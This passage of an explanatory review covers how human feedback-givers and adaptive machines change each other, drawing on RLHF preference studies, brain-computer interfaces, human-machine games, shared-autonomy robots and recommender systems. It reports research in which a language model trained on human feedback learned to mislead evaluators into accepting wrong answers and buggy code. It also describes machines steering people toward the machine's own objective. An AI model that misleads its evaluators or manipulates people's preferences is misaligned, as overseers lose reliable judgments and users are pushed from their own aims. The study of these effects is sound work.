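| Chance that a person prefers it, by partial return | 88% | 12% |
| Chance that a person prefers it, by regret | 2% | 98% |

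Someone who judges by regret will almost always pick B. A learner that assumes people judge by partial return might infer from this choice to pass up two coins that coins are bad, or that moving east is worth points in itself. Either inference would be wrong, even though the teacher knows what they want and has answered honestly.

When luck is involved, people can also judge by a third model, which the researchers call change in expected return. In another version of the task, the vehicle can enter a tunnel and come out of a randomly chosen one. A sheep stands on one of the exits, and hitting it loses 50 points and ends the trip. Someone who judges by regret marks down a driver who took a foolish risk, even if the vehicle came out in a good place, while someone who judges by change in expected return looks at the result. This model adds a segment's partial return to the most reward still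 available at the end, then subtracts the most that was available at the start. Without chance events, it gives the same preferences as regret. A person reviewing an AI's work on a software project also has to choose between judging the decision and judging the result when the AI guesses at a repair, skips the tests and happens to be right.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three ways to get people to follow a chosen preference model. In one, they showed subjects the partial return or regret of each segment while the subjects compared the segments. These subjects followed the chosen model closely, but this only proves that it can be done, because a developer who could calculate those numbers would already know the reward and wouldn't need to learn it.

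Other subjects were trained in one of the models without being shown any numbers, and they also followed it closely. For a third group, the researchers changed only the question they asked about the two segments. This moved choices in the intended direction, but the effect was statistically significant only for some models in some settings.

In a follow-up experiment, subjects learned to judge by regret and were then asked to do the same in a new task, but their choices there showed no sign of it. The researchers suspect that the procedure had tired the subjects out. Changing the question is a weaker method, but it takes much less effort because it needs no training sessions. For instance, a developer might ask which driver made better decisions instead of which trip went better.

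For most chatbot training, the choice between these models makes little difference, because teachers compare two single replies and so judge only one step. The choice matters more when people judge long conversations or an AI agent's work over many steps.

### Whether only the expression of preferences changed

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues stress that they weren't trying to change what people want. On their account, the underlying reward stayed the same, and the interventions changed only how people turned it into choices. This is close to true by construction in their experiments, because the researchers decided what coins and moves were worth and taught those values to the subjects. Nobody came with their own feelings about the coins, so the training had no personal preference to alter.

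The training showed no effect in the new task, which also fits their claim. If it had changed how people evaluate decisions in general, some of that change should have carried over. But tiredness could have hidden the change, so the result is weak evidence either way.

When teachers give feedback based on their own values, it is harder to tell whether training has helped them report those values or changed them. Suppose a developer asks people to compare conversations between an AI tutor and a student. Many of them may at first prefer the tutor that quickly gives the right answer. The developer trains them to ask whether each reply was the best one for the student's long-term progress, and they begin to prefer the tutor that gives hints. The training may have taught them a better way to report an aim they already had, or it may have persuaded them to care more about independence and less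 about getting the homework done.

To test whether the training changed people's preferences or only how they report them, a developer could ask them, before and after it, about a choice unrelated to the AI, such as which human tutor they would hire for their own child. If only the reporting changed, the answer should stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues didn't need this test for a task with coins and delivery vehicles, but a developer who uses their method for real conversations would.

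Their work also shows that a teacher who adopts the machine's way of judging doesn't necessarily spoil the data. In the example of the two segments above, the teacher picks B before training, and a learner that assumes partial return misreads the value of coins. After training, the teacher compares the points collected along the way and picks A, and the learner gets the value right, even though only the teacher has changed. The researchers report that making people conform to the model can improve the rewards that a system learns from them.

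They could establish this by comparing the learned reward with the true one, which they knew. When people rate toxicity or helpfulness, nobody has a true reward to compare with, so a developer couldn't tell directly whether the same training had improved the system or only raised agreement.

### When the outputs become harder to judge

Approval can also rise when people's standards haven't changed and the answers haven't improved. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues compared a language model's outputs before and after ordinary training with human feedback. Evaluators had a few minutes to judge whether each output was correct, and the researchers checked their judgments against known correct answers.

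One task was answering questions about long passages, and the other was writing programs. After training, the model was better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. Evaluators accepted about 24 more of every 100 wrong answers to the reading questions than before, and about 18 more of every 100 wrong programs. Wen and colleagues call this "U-Sophistry". The U stands for "unintended", because nobody had set out to make the model deceptive.

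The most likely explanation is that the outputs changed while the evaluators' idea of a correct program stayed the same, since a correct program is one that works. The training rewards whatever people approve of, and when a task is difficult, a convincing mistake can earn as much approval as a right answer. This differs from criteria drift because these evaluators would presumably agree that the program was wrong if someone pointed out the bug.

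This seriously complicates any attempt to explain a rise in approval. A held-out panel doesn't solve the problem, because its members are likely to miss the same well-hidden bug. For example, the separate labelers who preferred InstructGPT, like the original contractors, may have liked answers that only looked better. Detecting such answers requires verified answers to compare them with, or evaluators with enough time and help to check the work properly. Wen and colleagues call for more research on helping evaluators. A developer can start by having teachers run a program before they rate it.

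Over a longer period, the teacher might change as well. Someone who approves hundreds of confident, well-organised answers, and rarely finds out which ones were wrong, could come to treat those qualities as signs of correctness. Comparing outputs from before and after training doesn't reveal this change, but a developer could check for it by having evaluators judge outputs from the original model at intervals, as anchor items. If evaluators miss more of the errors in these outputs than they used to, they have become worse at judging, and the growing polish of newer answers can't fully explain the errors they miss.

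## Setting how fast each side learns: brain-computer interfaces

Developers choose how often to retrain an AI and how much to change it each time. These choices may also affect how much the teacher changes, since people need time to get used to a system before it changes again. The most detailed evidence comes from brain-computer interfaces and similar devices, where researchers can set how fast the machine adapts and record signals from the user's brain or muscles.

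### How a decoder and its user adapt to each other

In a brain-computer interface, an algorithm called the decoder turns the recorded activity of a group of neurons into movement. In a simple linear decoder, each neuron has one weight for rightward movement and another for upward movement. Suppose neuron A has weights of 2 and 0, and neuron B has weights of 0 and 1. If A fires three more times per second than usual and B fires four more times, a cursor moves right at a speed of 6 and up at a speed of 4. The user watches the cursor and tries to correct its path.

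*Brain computer interface learning for systems based on electrocorticography* (Hiremath, Chen and colleagues, 2015) describes two processes that make a brain-computer interface work. Researchers first calibrate the decoder. They might ask someone to move an arm, or imagine moving it, and choose the weights that best predict the movement from the recorded neural activity. The user then has to learn which activity moves the cursor where they want. The user's mapping from intended movement to neural activity is the encoder.

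People learn at very different speeds, depending on the task and the kind of recording. In studies that Hiremath and colleagues review, five people learned to steer a cursor in two dimensions within 12 to 36 minutes, while one person with paralysis needed 66 days of training to control a robotic arm in seven dimensions.

Control is good when the encoder and decoder match, so a change in either can improve it. Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, point out that when both adapt, it may be unclear which one produced the improvement. Similarly, when agreement between a teacher and a learner rises, it may be unclear whose change caused it.

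### Two learning rates

Suppose the cursor always heads 30° to the right of where the user wants it to go. The user can compensate by aiming to the left, and the decoder can compensate by rotating its output to the left. If the user's correction is u degrees and the decoder's is d degrees, the remaining error is

e = 30 − u − d.

After each round, both sides correct some fraction of the error:

u ← u + a·e

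d ← d + b·e

Here a is the user's learning rate and b is the decoder's. Putting the new values of u and d into the first equation shows that each round multiplies the error by 1 − a − b.

| User's rate (a) | Decoder's rate (b) | Error after one, two and three rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 12°, 4.8°, 1.9° | Settles, with 5° corrected by the user and 25° by the decoder |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 12°, 4.8°, 1.9° | Settles, with 25° corrected by the user and 5° by the decoder |
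| 0.9 | 1.3 | −36°, 43°, −52° | Overshoots further each time |

The errors in the first two rows are identical, although the decoder did most of the adapting in one case and the user did in the other. A researcher can't determine from the errors alone which of the two adapted more.

In the last row, either the user or the decoder could have corrected most of the error alone. With a fixed decoder, the user would cut the error from 30° to 3° in one round. With a user who never adapted, the decoder would overshoot to −9°, then return to 2.7°. When both adapt, they correct the same error at once, and the cursor swings further off course each round. A decoder that performs well with a slow learner can therefore fail with a fast one.

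Taking turns solves this problem. If the user corrects first while the decoder stays fixed, the error falls to 3°, and the decoder then brings it to −0.9°. But the order affects who adapts more. A user who goes first corrects 27° of the original 30°, while a user who goes second only has to undo the decoder's 9° overshoot.

Real users don't learn at a constant rate, and their signals are noisy. Still, *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* (Dadarlat, Canfield and Orsborn, 2023) reports that more realistic models also become unstable when the two learning rates are poorly matched.

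Madduri (2024), in *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, tested how the decoder's speed of adaptation affected 14 people. They used the muscles of one forearm to make a cursor follow a moving target, while electrodes on the skin picked up the muscle activity. Madduri couldn't know in advance how fast each person would learn, so she compared a slowly adapting decoder with a fast one. People followed the target less accurately with the fast decoder, and their estimated encoders changed less during each five-minute trial. Madduri suggests that the fast decoder may have changed too quickly for them to keep up.

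Madduri, Amy Orsborn, Sam Burden and colleagues published this line of work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, using game theory to predict how the user and decoder would affect each other. In Gillam (2026), *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, Orsborn welcomes the chance to design interfaces that shape good outcomes for people. Changing the user can be the purpose of such a device, as in Burden's example of a rehabilitation device that draws out muscle activity a patient finds hard to produce. A doctoral thesis from the same university, *Feature Selection and Decoder Design for Closed-loop Neural Interface Learning* (2026), also found that the decoder's adaptation settings governed how fast users learned, in a task where they both followed a target and made discrete choices.

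It is harder to establish how much the users changed. The researchers estimated each user's encoder by fitting a linear relationship between what happened on the screen and the person's muscle activity. Waggoner (2026), in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces*, objects that this estimate can change even if the user's way of responding hasn't. Suppose someone's effort rises by one unit for every centimetre of error up to 10 cm, then stays at 10 units. If the errors are all about 5 cm, the estimate will be one unit per centimetre. If a worse decoder produces errors of about 20 cm, the estimate will fall to half a unit per centimetre, although the person is following the same rule.

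Waggoner also proves that a user can change while the estimate stays the same. He recommends making small random changes to the decoder to help researchers separate the user's response from the effect of the changing conditions.

The muscle recordings give some further evidence that people adapted. In all 14 participants, the muscle activity for a given intended direction of movement differed between the first and last 30 seconds of the trials. But the decoder had also changed by then, so the recordings can't fully answer Waggoner's objection. A developer could similarly mistake a change in the learner for a change in the teacher. If a learner's comments become milder during training, the teacher will call fewer of them toxic even if the teacher's standard hasn't changed.

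### Changes in the user's neurons

Many neurons in the brain's motor cortex fire most when an arm moves in one direction, called the neuron's preferred direction, and less when it moves in other directions. This pattern is the neuron's tuning. Hiremath and colleagues cite experiments by Taylor and colleagues and by Jarosiewicz and colleagues as evidence that learning to use an interface can change the preferred direction and the strength of the tuning.

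Ganguly and Carmena (2009), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, followed the same neurons in two macaques for up to 19 days without changing the decoder. One monkey controlled a cursor with 15 neurons and the other with 10. The cursor's paths became straighter with practice. In the monkey with 15 neurons, performance levelled off after day 8, and 14 of the 15 neurons showed no significant change in preferred direction from day 9 to day 19. Both monkeys could eventually perform accurately from the start of a session.

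The monkeys also learned to use decoders whose weights the researchers had randomly reassigned among the neurons. After mastering one decoder, a monkey could learn a second without losing the ability to use the first, according to the review *Creating new functional circuits for action via brain-machine interfaces*.

The tuning measurements are more open to dispute. In a commentary on *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, Lebedev (2017) accepts that the monkeys learned to use fixed decoders but questions what the tuning changes reveal about their brains. If the decoder moves the cursor right whenever a neuron fires, the neuron will appear to prefer rightward movement even if its firing is meaningless. Its apparent preference also depends on which other neurons fire at the same time. After Ganguly and Carmena tried to account for changes in the cursor's path, the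 tuning still seemed to change as the monkeys learned. Lebedev considers their analysis inadequate because it didn't match the way the decoder combined activity from the previous second.

Even if the measurements were undisputed, a change in neural activity could have a simple explanation. When researchers rotate a decoder's output, users can often compensate within tens to hundreds of attempts, and Dadarlat and colleagues report that much of this early learning is re-aiming. If the rotation sends the cursor too far right, the user aims to the left of the target. The brain produces the same patterns of activity as before but uses them for different targets. Teachers do something similar when they choose labels to steer the system.

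There are also limits on what users can learn quickly. Neurons' activity tends to rise and fall together in certain combinations, and a decoder may require combinations the brain doesn't normally produce. Lebedev cites work by Sadtler and colleagues showing that learning is easier when the decoder relies on some patterns of activity than on others. According to Dadarlat and colleagues, users can learn a decoder within a day if it preserves the existing correlations between neurons, but need several days if it requires new ones. Users also can't learn some tasks if their only feedback is whether they succeeded or failed.

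Teachers may likewise adapt more easily to some systems than to others. For example, they may find it easier to relax a rule they already use than to adopt an unfamiliar one. Developers can't predict from the neural evidence which changes in judgement will be easy.

### How often to refit the decoder

Studies reviewed by Dadarlat and colleagues found that refitting a decoder from scratch every day disrupts the user's learning, particularly when researchers also change which neural signals the decoder uses. When researchers adjust the decoder only occasionally, users still develop a stable skill, much as they do with a fixed decoder, but they change the relationship between their neural activity and the cursor's movement less, presumably because the decoder has done some of the adapting.

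Someone designing an artificial limb wants to avoid disrupting the user's learning. A developer collecting judgements may want some disruption, because frequent changes to the learner might keep the teacher from adopting the learner's way of judging. But those changes could also make the teacher's standards less consistent if each new version prompts new criteria, as Shankar and colleagues expect.

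*Co-adaptive Training Improves Efficacy...* (Abu-Rmileh, Zakkay and colleagues, 2019) used a schedule close to turn-taking. Eighteen people played a video game over four days by imagining squeezing a ball with one hand or the other. Electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity, and a decoder used it to aim a laser beam at a spaceship. From the second day, nine people kept the same decoder. For the other nine, the researchers refitted the decoder between six-minute runs, using data from the two most recent runs, and left it fixed during each run.

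Between the start of day 2 and the end of day 4, accuracy fell by 2.3% on average in the group with the fixed decoder and rose by 11.3% in the group whose decoder was refitted. The improvement happened within each day, while both groups tended to get worse between days. Each refit used only two runs of data, so the researchers argue that the improvement can't have come from training the decoder on more and more data, and must partly reflect changes in the participants' brain signals.

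That is plausible, but refitting would also have helped with changes unrelated to learning, such as electrodes sitting in slightly different places each day. The group whose decoder was refitted started with lower accuracy, 75.3% versus 80.1% at the end of day 1, so it had more room to improve. Individual results varied widely.

An interface that adapts continuously can also improve the match mainly by following the user. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi (2020), in *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface*, had 20 people control a cursor by moving their arms. Sensors produced eight signals, which the interface reduced to two directions on the screen. For half the participants, the interface kept updating this conversion to fit the movements they were making:

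new map = (1 − η) × old map + η × estimate from the latest movement.

With η at 0.01, each new movement sample contributes 1% of the updated map. A higher η makes the map adapt to the user faster, but De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi warn that it can also make the system unstable.

After 18 minutes of practice, people with the adaptive map made fewer movements that had no effect on the cursor. People with a fixed map had also simplified their movements, but not in a way that fitted the interface. The algorithm was designed to move the map towards the user, so the closer match in the adaptive group isn't evidence that its members had learned more about the interface. De Santis and Mussa-Ivaldi suggest that in rehabilitation the interface should instead draw patients away from their established movements and towards the ones they need to recover.

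### When a fixed decoder is enough

Merel and colleagues argue that, under certain assumptions, the decoder does not need to adapt after the user starts learning. Co-adaptation eventually produces some pair of encoder and decoder. If researchers can work out the best pair in advance, they can give the user that fixed decoder from the start. A user who learns the matching encoder will then perform at least as well as any user whose decoder adapted.

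Co-adaptation may even stop at a worse combination of user strategy and decoder. Suppose up-and-down hand movements give a cleaner signal than side-to-side ones. Performance is 70 out of 100 when the user and decoder both rely on side-to-side movements, 90 when both rely on up-and-down movements, and 40 when they don't match. If both start with side-to-side movements, performance drops to 40 when only one of them switches, so step-by-step improvement never gets past 70. A fixed up-and-down decoder is frustrating at first, but the user can eventually reach 90.

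Merel and colleagues tested a similar situation with four people, whose arm movements drove a set of simulated neurons. In nearly every comparison, participants reached targets faster with a decoder computed in advance than with one fitted to their natural movements. This showed that people could learn the unfamiliar decoder within minutes. But they didn't compare the precomputed decoder with one that adapted during use, so the experiment didn't directly test their claim about co-adaptation.

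The theoretical result depends most on the user learning the decoder fully. Researchers also have to know which encoders the user can learn and how noisy the signals are, and both have to stay much the same. Merel and colleagues further assume that the relationship between intention and neural activity is linear, that the decoder is a Kalman filter, which is a common type, and that the user tries to minimise the same error as the machine.

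Abu-Rmileh and colleagues' experiment didn't meet these conditions. The brain signals changed from day to day, and the fixed decoder was fitted to data from the first day. Their results therefore don't contradict the theory, but they suggest it may be of limited use when signals drift. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) proves that under different assumptions, co-adaptation can do better than learning with a fixed decoder.

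In the toxicity example, if the learner stayed fixed and the teacher adapted to it fully, the teacher would move all the way to the learner's boundary of 70. The same arrangement is harmless in a brain-computer interface because the user and the machine share a target that neither of them set.

### A target that neither side can move

The researchers decide where the target appears on the screen, so a monkey may completely change the neural activity it uses to move a cursor left, but it must still reach the same target to succeed. These experiments therefore provide evidence that the neural code changed, but not that the goal did. If users had come to prefer wherever the cursor landed, their performance would have got worse.

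A teacher who labels comments for toxicity has no fixed target like the one on a cursor user's screen. In the model with two learning rates, the 30° gap could close only if the user or decoder compensated for it. When someone teaches an AI to recognize toxicity, the gap between them can also close because the teacher decides that the AI's boundary was reasonable. The model would need a third update rule for how the goal changes, and that rule's learning rate can't be estimated from cursor experiments.

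The timing also differs. Someone using a brain-computer interface sees the effect of their neural activity almost immediately and tries to reduce the error. In the contract Lambert describes, comparisons arrive in weekly batches, so a teacher may judge many outputs before seeing how their answers have affected the system. The teacher may also have no particular wish to agree with the system.

A weekly schedule still gives the teacher a long time with one version of the learner. To test whether this matters, a developer could randomly assign teachers to a learner retrained daily or one retrained weekly, then compare how their judgements of the same anchor items change. Both groups would need to see about the same number of outputs, or a difference could come from the amount of practice rather than the schedule.

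## Choosing what the machine optimises: robots and adaptation games

A teacher and an AI in training may have different objectives, unlike a cursor's user and decoder. The developer chooses the AI's objective and what the AI can adjust to reach it, and both choices affect which of them, teacher or AI, adapts to the other. Researchers have studied this in games that assign a person and a machine different goals, and with robots designed to change a person's plan.

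### A game with two sets of costs

*Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) describes three online experiments, each with 20 people, that tested game theory using a computer mouse and a black bar. Sam Burden later helped apply game theory to muscle-controlled cursors. *Scientific Reports* published a version of the paper in August 2025.

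Each participant moved a cursor left or right to choose a number h between −1 and 1. The machine chose its own number, m, which the participant couldn't see. Both numbers affected the height of the bar, and the researchers told participants to keep the bar as small as possible. Its height represented the person's cost:

c_H = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

The researchers gave the machine a different cost:

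c_M = m²/2 + h² − hm

The person's cost is lowest when h is 0.1 and m is 0.7, and the machine's is lowest when both numbers are 0. Neither side controls both numbers, so neither can reach its lowest cost alone. Game theory offers several predictions of where h and m will end up.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own number. The person's best choice for a given m is h = m/3 − 2/15, where the slope of their cost is zero. The machine's best choice for a given h is m = h. Both conditions hold only when h and m are both −0.2.

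At a Stackelberg equilibrium, one side leads by choosing with the other's response in mind. If the person leads, they can count on the machine to match them. Replacing m with h turns the person's cost into

0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096,

which is lowest at h = 0.2, so m is 0.2 as well.

In a third kind of equilibrium, each side has a correct expectation of how the other responds to small changes. Economists call this a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. Putting each pair of numbers into the two formulas gives the costs:

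| Outcome | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person's optimum | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.185 |
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, person leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly anticipates the other | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Machine's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

### Three ways for the machine to adapt

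In the first experiment, the machine repeatedly moved its number in the direction that lowered its own cost:

m ← m − α(m − h)

When the machine's adaptation rate, α, was 0, the machine stayed at −0.2, and when α was 1, it copied the person's number immediately. Participants played two 40-second rounds at each of seven rates. Their choices were close to the Nash equilibrium at the slowest rate and close to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person leading at the fastest.

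The person therefore did better against a fast machine, probably because the bar then showed the result of a move after the machine had responded, so the participant could find the best point on the line where m equals h. Against a slow machine, the bar mostly showed the effect of the person's own move. Chasnov and colleagues point out that if participants had simply moved downhill on their immediate cost, as the machine did, changing the machine's speed would not have changed where the two settled. But a fast machine isn't always better for the person. Madduri's participants steered less accurately with a fast decoder.

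In the second experiment, the machine set its number, m, by the rule m = Lh, where h was the person's number, and chose L using a model of how the person responded. To measure that response, it played pairs of 20-second rounds, added a small constant to the rule in one round of each pair, and compared the person's numbers. With L at 1, the theory predicts that the person lowers h by 0.02 for every 0.1 that m rises. The machine then switched to the L that would be best if the person kept responding that way, about 1.17. After the person adapted to the new rule, the machine measured the response again.

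Over ten repetitions, participants moved towards the outcome at which each side correctly anticipates the other, but on average stopped slightly short of it. At that outcome, the machine's cost is more than twice what it was at the Stackelberg equilibrium, where the process began, while the person's cost is a quarter lower. Modelling the person made the machine worse off because it treated the person's way of responding as fixed, when the person responded differently each time the rule changed.

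The third experiment used the simplest method. The machine again followed m = Lh, but it tried two slightly different values of L in each pair of rounds, compared its own cost in the two, and moved L in the better direction. L started at 1, where the person's best choice is 0.2. At 0.7 their best choice is about 0.09. When L reaches 5/11, the terms 2h/15 and −22m/75 in the person's cost cancel out, leaving

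0.096 + 0.397h².

Any move away from 0 now makes the bar taller. A participant who follows the instructions perfectly will choose 0, which is the machine's optimum.

By the last of the ten repetitions, the machine's cost did not differ significantly from its minimum. The result held when the researchers started from a different rule, moved the machine's optimum to other nearby points, or used cost functions of another form. Of the three methods, only this one took the pair to the machine's optimum.

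In doing so, it raised the person's cost by a fifth, from 0.080 at the starting point to 0.096. This is still well below their cost of 0.144 at the Nash equilibrium, so a person would prefer the machine that steered them to one that stayed at −0.2.

### Steering without knowing what the person wants

The machine in the third experiment steered people to its own optimum without estimating their cost function. It needed only its own cost and the ability to test different rules. Other systems do estimate the person's costs. In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance*, ten people alternated between actively tracking a target and staying passive for a minute at a time, and the controller inferred from their movements how much weight they put on accuracy. Its estimate levelled off within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped quickly when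 they stopped. A developer can inspect an estimate like that and notice if the system is acting against it, which was not possible with the machine in the third experiment.

A developer could repeat the third experiment by accident. Suppose they try two labelling interfaces each week, keep the one that produces more agreement between teachers and the learner, and then test a variation on it. The agreement rate takes the place of the machine's cost, and the developer doesn't need to find out what the teachers want. If an interface raises agreement by making the learner's suggestion easier to accept, this procedure will select it. Comparing the interfaces by how well the resulting learner agrees with a held-out panel would remove that advantage.

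What people can see also affects the outcome. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the first experiment with new costs and groups of 30 people. Most participants controlled two numbers by moving the cursor in two dimensions. Slow machines again led to the Nash equilibrium, and fast ones to the Stackelberg equilibrium that favours the person.

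In one version, the researchers replaced the single measure of cost with a grid of 49 shaded dots showing what the person's cost would be at nearby positions. With this extra information, people ended up closer to the Nash equilibrium, the worse of the two for them. The grid was accurate only for the machine's current choice, which changed as soon as the person moved. Isa and colleagues suggest that people relied on the grid most when the machine was slow and its responses were hard to predict.

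Teachers could make a similar mistake with a tool that previews how a label would change the current learner. If the tool leaves out how the retrained learner will behave in the next batch, a teacher who follows it carefully may get a worse result than one who watches what happens over several rounds.

### Robots that guide some people and yield to others

Robotics researchers have designed objectives that determine whether the person or the robot gives way when they disagree. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) studied a robot arm that people steered with a joystick to clear two bottles off a table. The person might steer towards the left bottle when the robot's objective rewards the right one more.

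The joystick only sends requests, and the robot controls how the arm moves. A robot that maximised the reward for the task alone would ignore the person, so the researchers added a penalty for disagreement. The robot earned 11 points for the better bottle and 10 for the other, and lost up to 0.32 points for every step in which it seemed to be heading for a different bottle from the person. Ignoring the model's small discount for later rewards, three steps of disagreement at the full penalty lose the robot 0.96 points, slightly less than the one-point difference between the bottles. A fourth step makes the loss greater than that difference.

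Whether the robot should insist therefore depends on how soon the person is likely to change their mind. The model represents this with adaptability, the probability that a person who sees the robot pursuing another goal will switch to that goal. Someone with an adaptability of 0 never switches, and someone with an adaptability of 1 switches straight away. Adaptability is written α, like the adaptation rate in the bar game, but the two are unrelated.

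A new user's adaptability is unknown, so the robot assigns a probability to each of five possible values and updates these probabilities as the person acts. Suppose each value starts with a probability of 0.2, and the robot then moves clearly towards the bottle on the right while the person is steering left. A person with an adaptability of 0.25 has a 75% chance of continuing to steer left. If the person does continue, the robot multiplies that value's probability, 0.2, by 0.75 to get 0.15. The products for all five values add up to 0.5, so the robot divides 0.15 by 0.5 to get a new probability of 30%.

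| Adaptability | Belief at the start | Belief if the person keeps steering left | Belief if the person switches to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Average adaptability | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If the person refuses a second time, the average falls to about 0.17. The robot soon has little reason to keep insisting, so it goes to the left bottle. The full system also allows for clumsy joystick movements, so it has to estimate the person's preferred bottle and their adaptability at the same time.

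Nikolaidis and colleagues tested this robot with 51 people, who each cleared the table three times. One group used the robot just described, a second used one that always followed the person's preference, and a third used one that always went for its own bottle. Before the trials, participants said which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers made the other one the robot's better option.

Of the 16 people with the mutually adaptive robot, 12 steered to the robot's bottle in at least one trial, and nine did so in the last trial. Only two of the 17 people with the obedient robot ever changed bottles. In the first group, all but one of those who switched gave reasons related to the robot's behaviour. The difference between the groups is good evidence that the robot caused most of the switching.

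Participants' trust in the mutually adaptive robot averaged 3.94 out of 5, which was significantly higher than for the robot that always insisted and not significantly different from the obedient one. With groups this small, a moderate loss of trust could have gone undetected. The researchers had told the first two groups that "the robot has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They don't report telling the third group this, so surprise may explain some of its lower trust.

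Teams with the mutually adaptive robot scored significantly higher on performance than teams with the obedient one. But a team scored 11 for the robot's bottle and 10 for the person's, and the researchers had defined the robot's bottle as better only because the participant hadn't chosen it. The higher score therefore measures how often people gave way, and it would have been just as high if the robot had chosen badly.

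This experiment comes unusually close to measuring how much of an agreement is due to the person adapting. If the robot yielded to the seven people who kept their own bottle in the last trial, as its design intended, then every pair ended in agreement, nine because the person gave way and seven because the robot did. Researchers could count these cases only because they had recorded each person's choice before the robot moved.

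Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017), in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, report that mutual adaptation also improved performance, with similar levels of trust, in a navigation task and in a task where a person and a robot carried a table together. Kumar and colleagues list 69 participants for the table-carrying study.

If a learner treated teachers this way, it would learn its standard from the stubborn ones and teach it to the adaptable ones. Both groups would end up agreeing with the learner, but only the stubborn teachers' final labels would reflect their original views.

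### Changed actions and unchanged goals

None of these experiments shows that a machine changed what people wanted. The researchers set the person's goal in both the bar game and the cursor experiments, and it stayed the same throughout. Participants who moved from 0.2 to 0 were still trying to make the bar small, and they made it as small as the machine's rule allowed.

The participants with the robot arm started with a preference of their own, but the bottles stood in symmetrical positions and nothing in the task favoured either one, so they lost little by giving it up. The study ended with a questionnaire and an interview. Participants didn't choose a bottle again without the robot, so we can't tell whether any of them had come to prefer the other bottle or had just gone along with the robot. The adaptability parameter doesn't separate these cases either, because it is the probability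 that a person switches for any reason, including persuasion, boredom or curiosity.

The bar game shows that a machine can change people's answers without any model of their aims, but it does not show how often their standards then change too. An experiment could test this by letting participants choose their own goal, such as picking which of several pictures they find most attractive, and asking them again a few days after the machine has steered them.

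### When the robot has better information

One reply is that people should sometimes give way to the robot. A user may be steering a robot arm towards a grasp that will slip, or be about to put a heavy box on top of a fragile one. Nikolaidis and his co-authors argue that robots increasingly have information that people lack. In those cases, they argue, the robot should optimise its own reward function instead of the person's stated preference, and guide the person towards a better way of doing the task.

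*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) sets out conditions under which this works. The person and the robot receive the same payoff from any combination of actions. The robot knows these payoffs, but the person may be mistaken about some of them. For example, the person may not realise that the robot can't detect a green bin on the table and will knock another bin to the floor if it reaches for the nearest bottle.

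In this model, each time the person watches the robot take an action, there is some probability that they find out what that action really leads to. Failing on purpose can therefore be worthwhile for the robot. Suppose a safe action earns 4 points a round. A better action earns nothing until the person understands that they need to move the bin, and 10 points a round after that. Each failure has a 50% chance of teaching them.

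With two rounds left, playing safe earns 8 points. Failing first earns an average of 7, because the second round is worth 10 or 4 with equal probability. With three rounds left, playing safe earns 12, while failing first earns an average of 14, since the remaining two rounds together are worth 20 or 8. Whether the robot teaches therefore depends on how far ahead it plans. In the researchers' table-clearing experiment, a robot using their model performed significantly better than robots that assumed people would adopt the robot's whole strategy.

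This kind of influence is easier to defend than the kind in the bar game. The person ends up with a truer belief about the bin and still wants a clear table. They can also see for themselves that the bin fell.

People can pass on what they learn from a machine. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* compared groups of people over several generations. In some groups, the first generation of learners had machine players to learn from. Those learners chose the moves the machine would have made more often than people in all-human groups did. The difference persisted in the fourth generation, though the estimated effect was a little over half as large. The groups with machine players also earned higher rewards, so the machine's strategy was better in this case.

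One participant discovered the best strategy independently, and that person and the participants who followed also made more machine-like moves. People can therefore grow to resemble a machine without being influenced by it, if both arrive at the same good answer separately. The researchers could tell that the answer was good because the task had an objective score.

The conditions hold for only part of what a teacher does. A learner might correctly flag a harmless-looking phrase as a coded insult, and the teacher can look up the phrase to confirm this, then apply their own standard. But if the teacher sets the toxicity threshold at 40 and the learner sets it at 70, the teacher may not have missed any fact. The learner's threshold came from its earlier training, and no shared payoff shows that 70 is better. Before having the learner guide teachers on such a question, a developer would need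 evidence that its answer is better. Agreement from teachers the learner has already guided can't count as that evidence.

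## Deciding how far ahead the machine optimises: recommender systems

In the bin example, the robot benefited from failing on purpose with three rounds left but not with two. The planning horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count when a developer trains a system. With a longer horizon, a system can learn to accept a loss now for a larger gain later, and sometimes that gain comes from changing the person.

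Researchers have studied this mostly in recommender systems, which choose the videos, posts or products that people see. Suppose a video site has 20 good jazz videos and 20,000 good football clips. A jazz lover will run out of things to watch much sooner than a football fan. If the developer rewards the system only for the next click, it will show the jazz lover jazz. If the reward covers a year of clicks, the system gets more reward by turning the jazz lover into a football fan, even if the first few football clips don't interest them.

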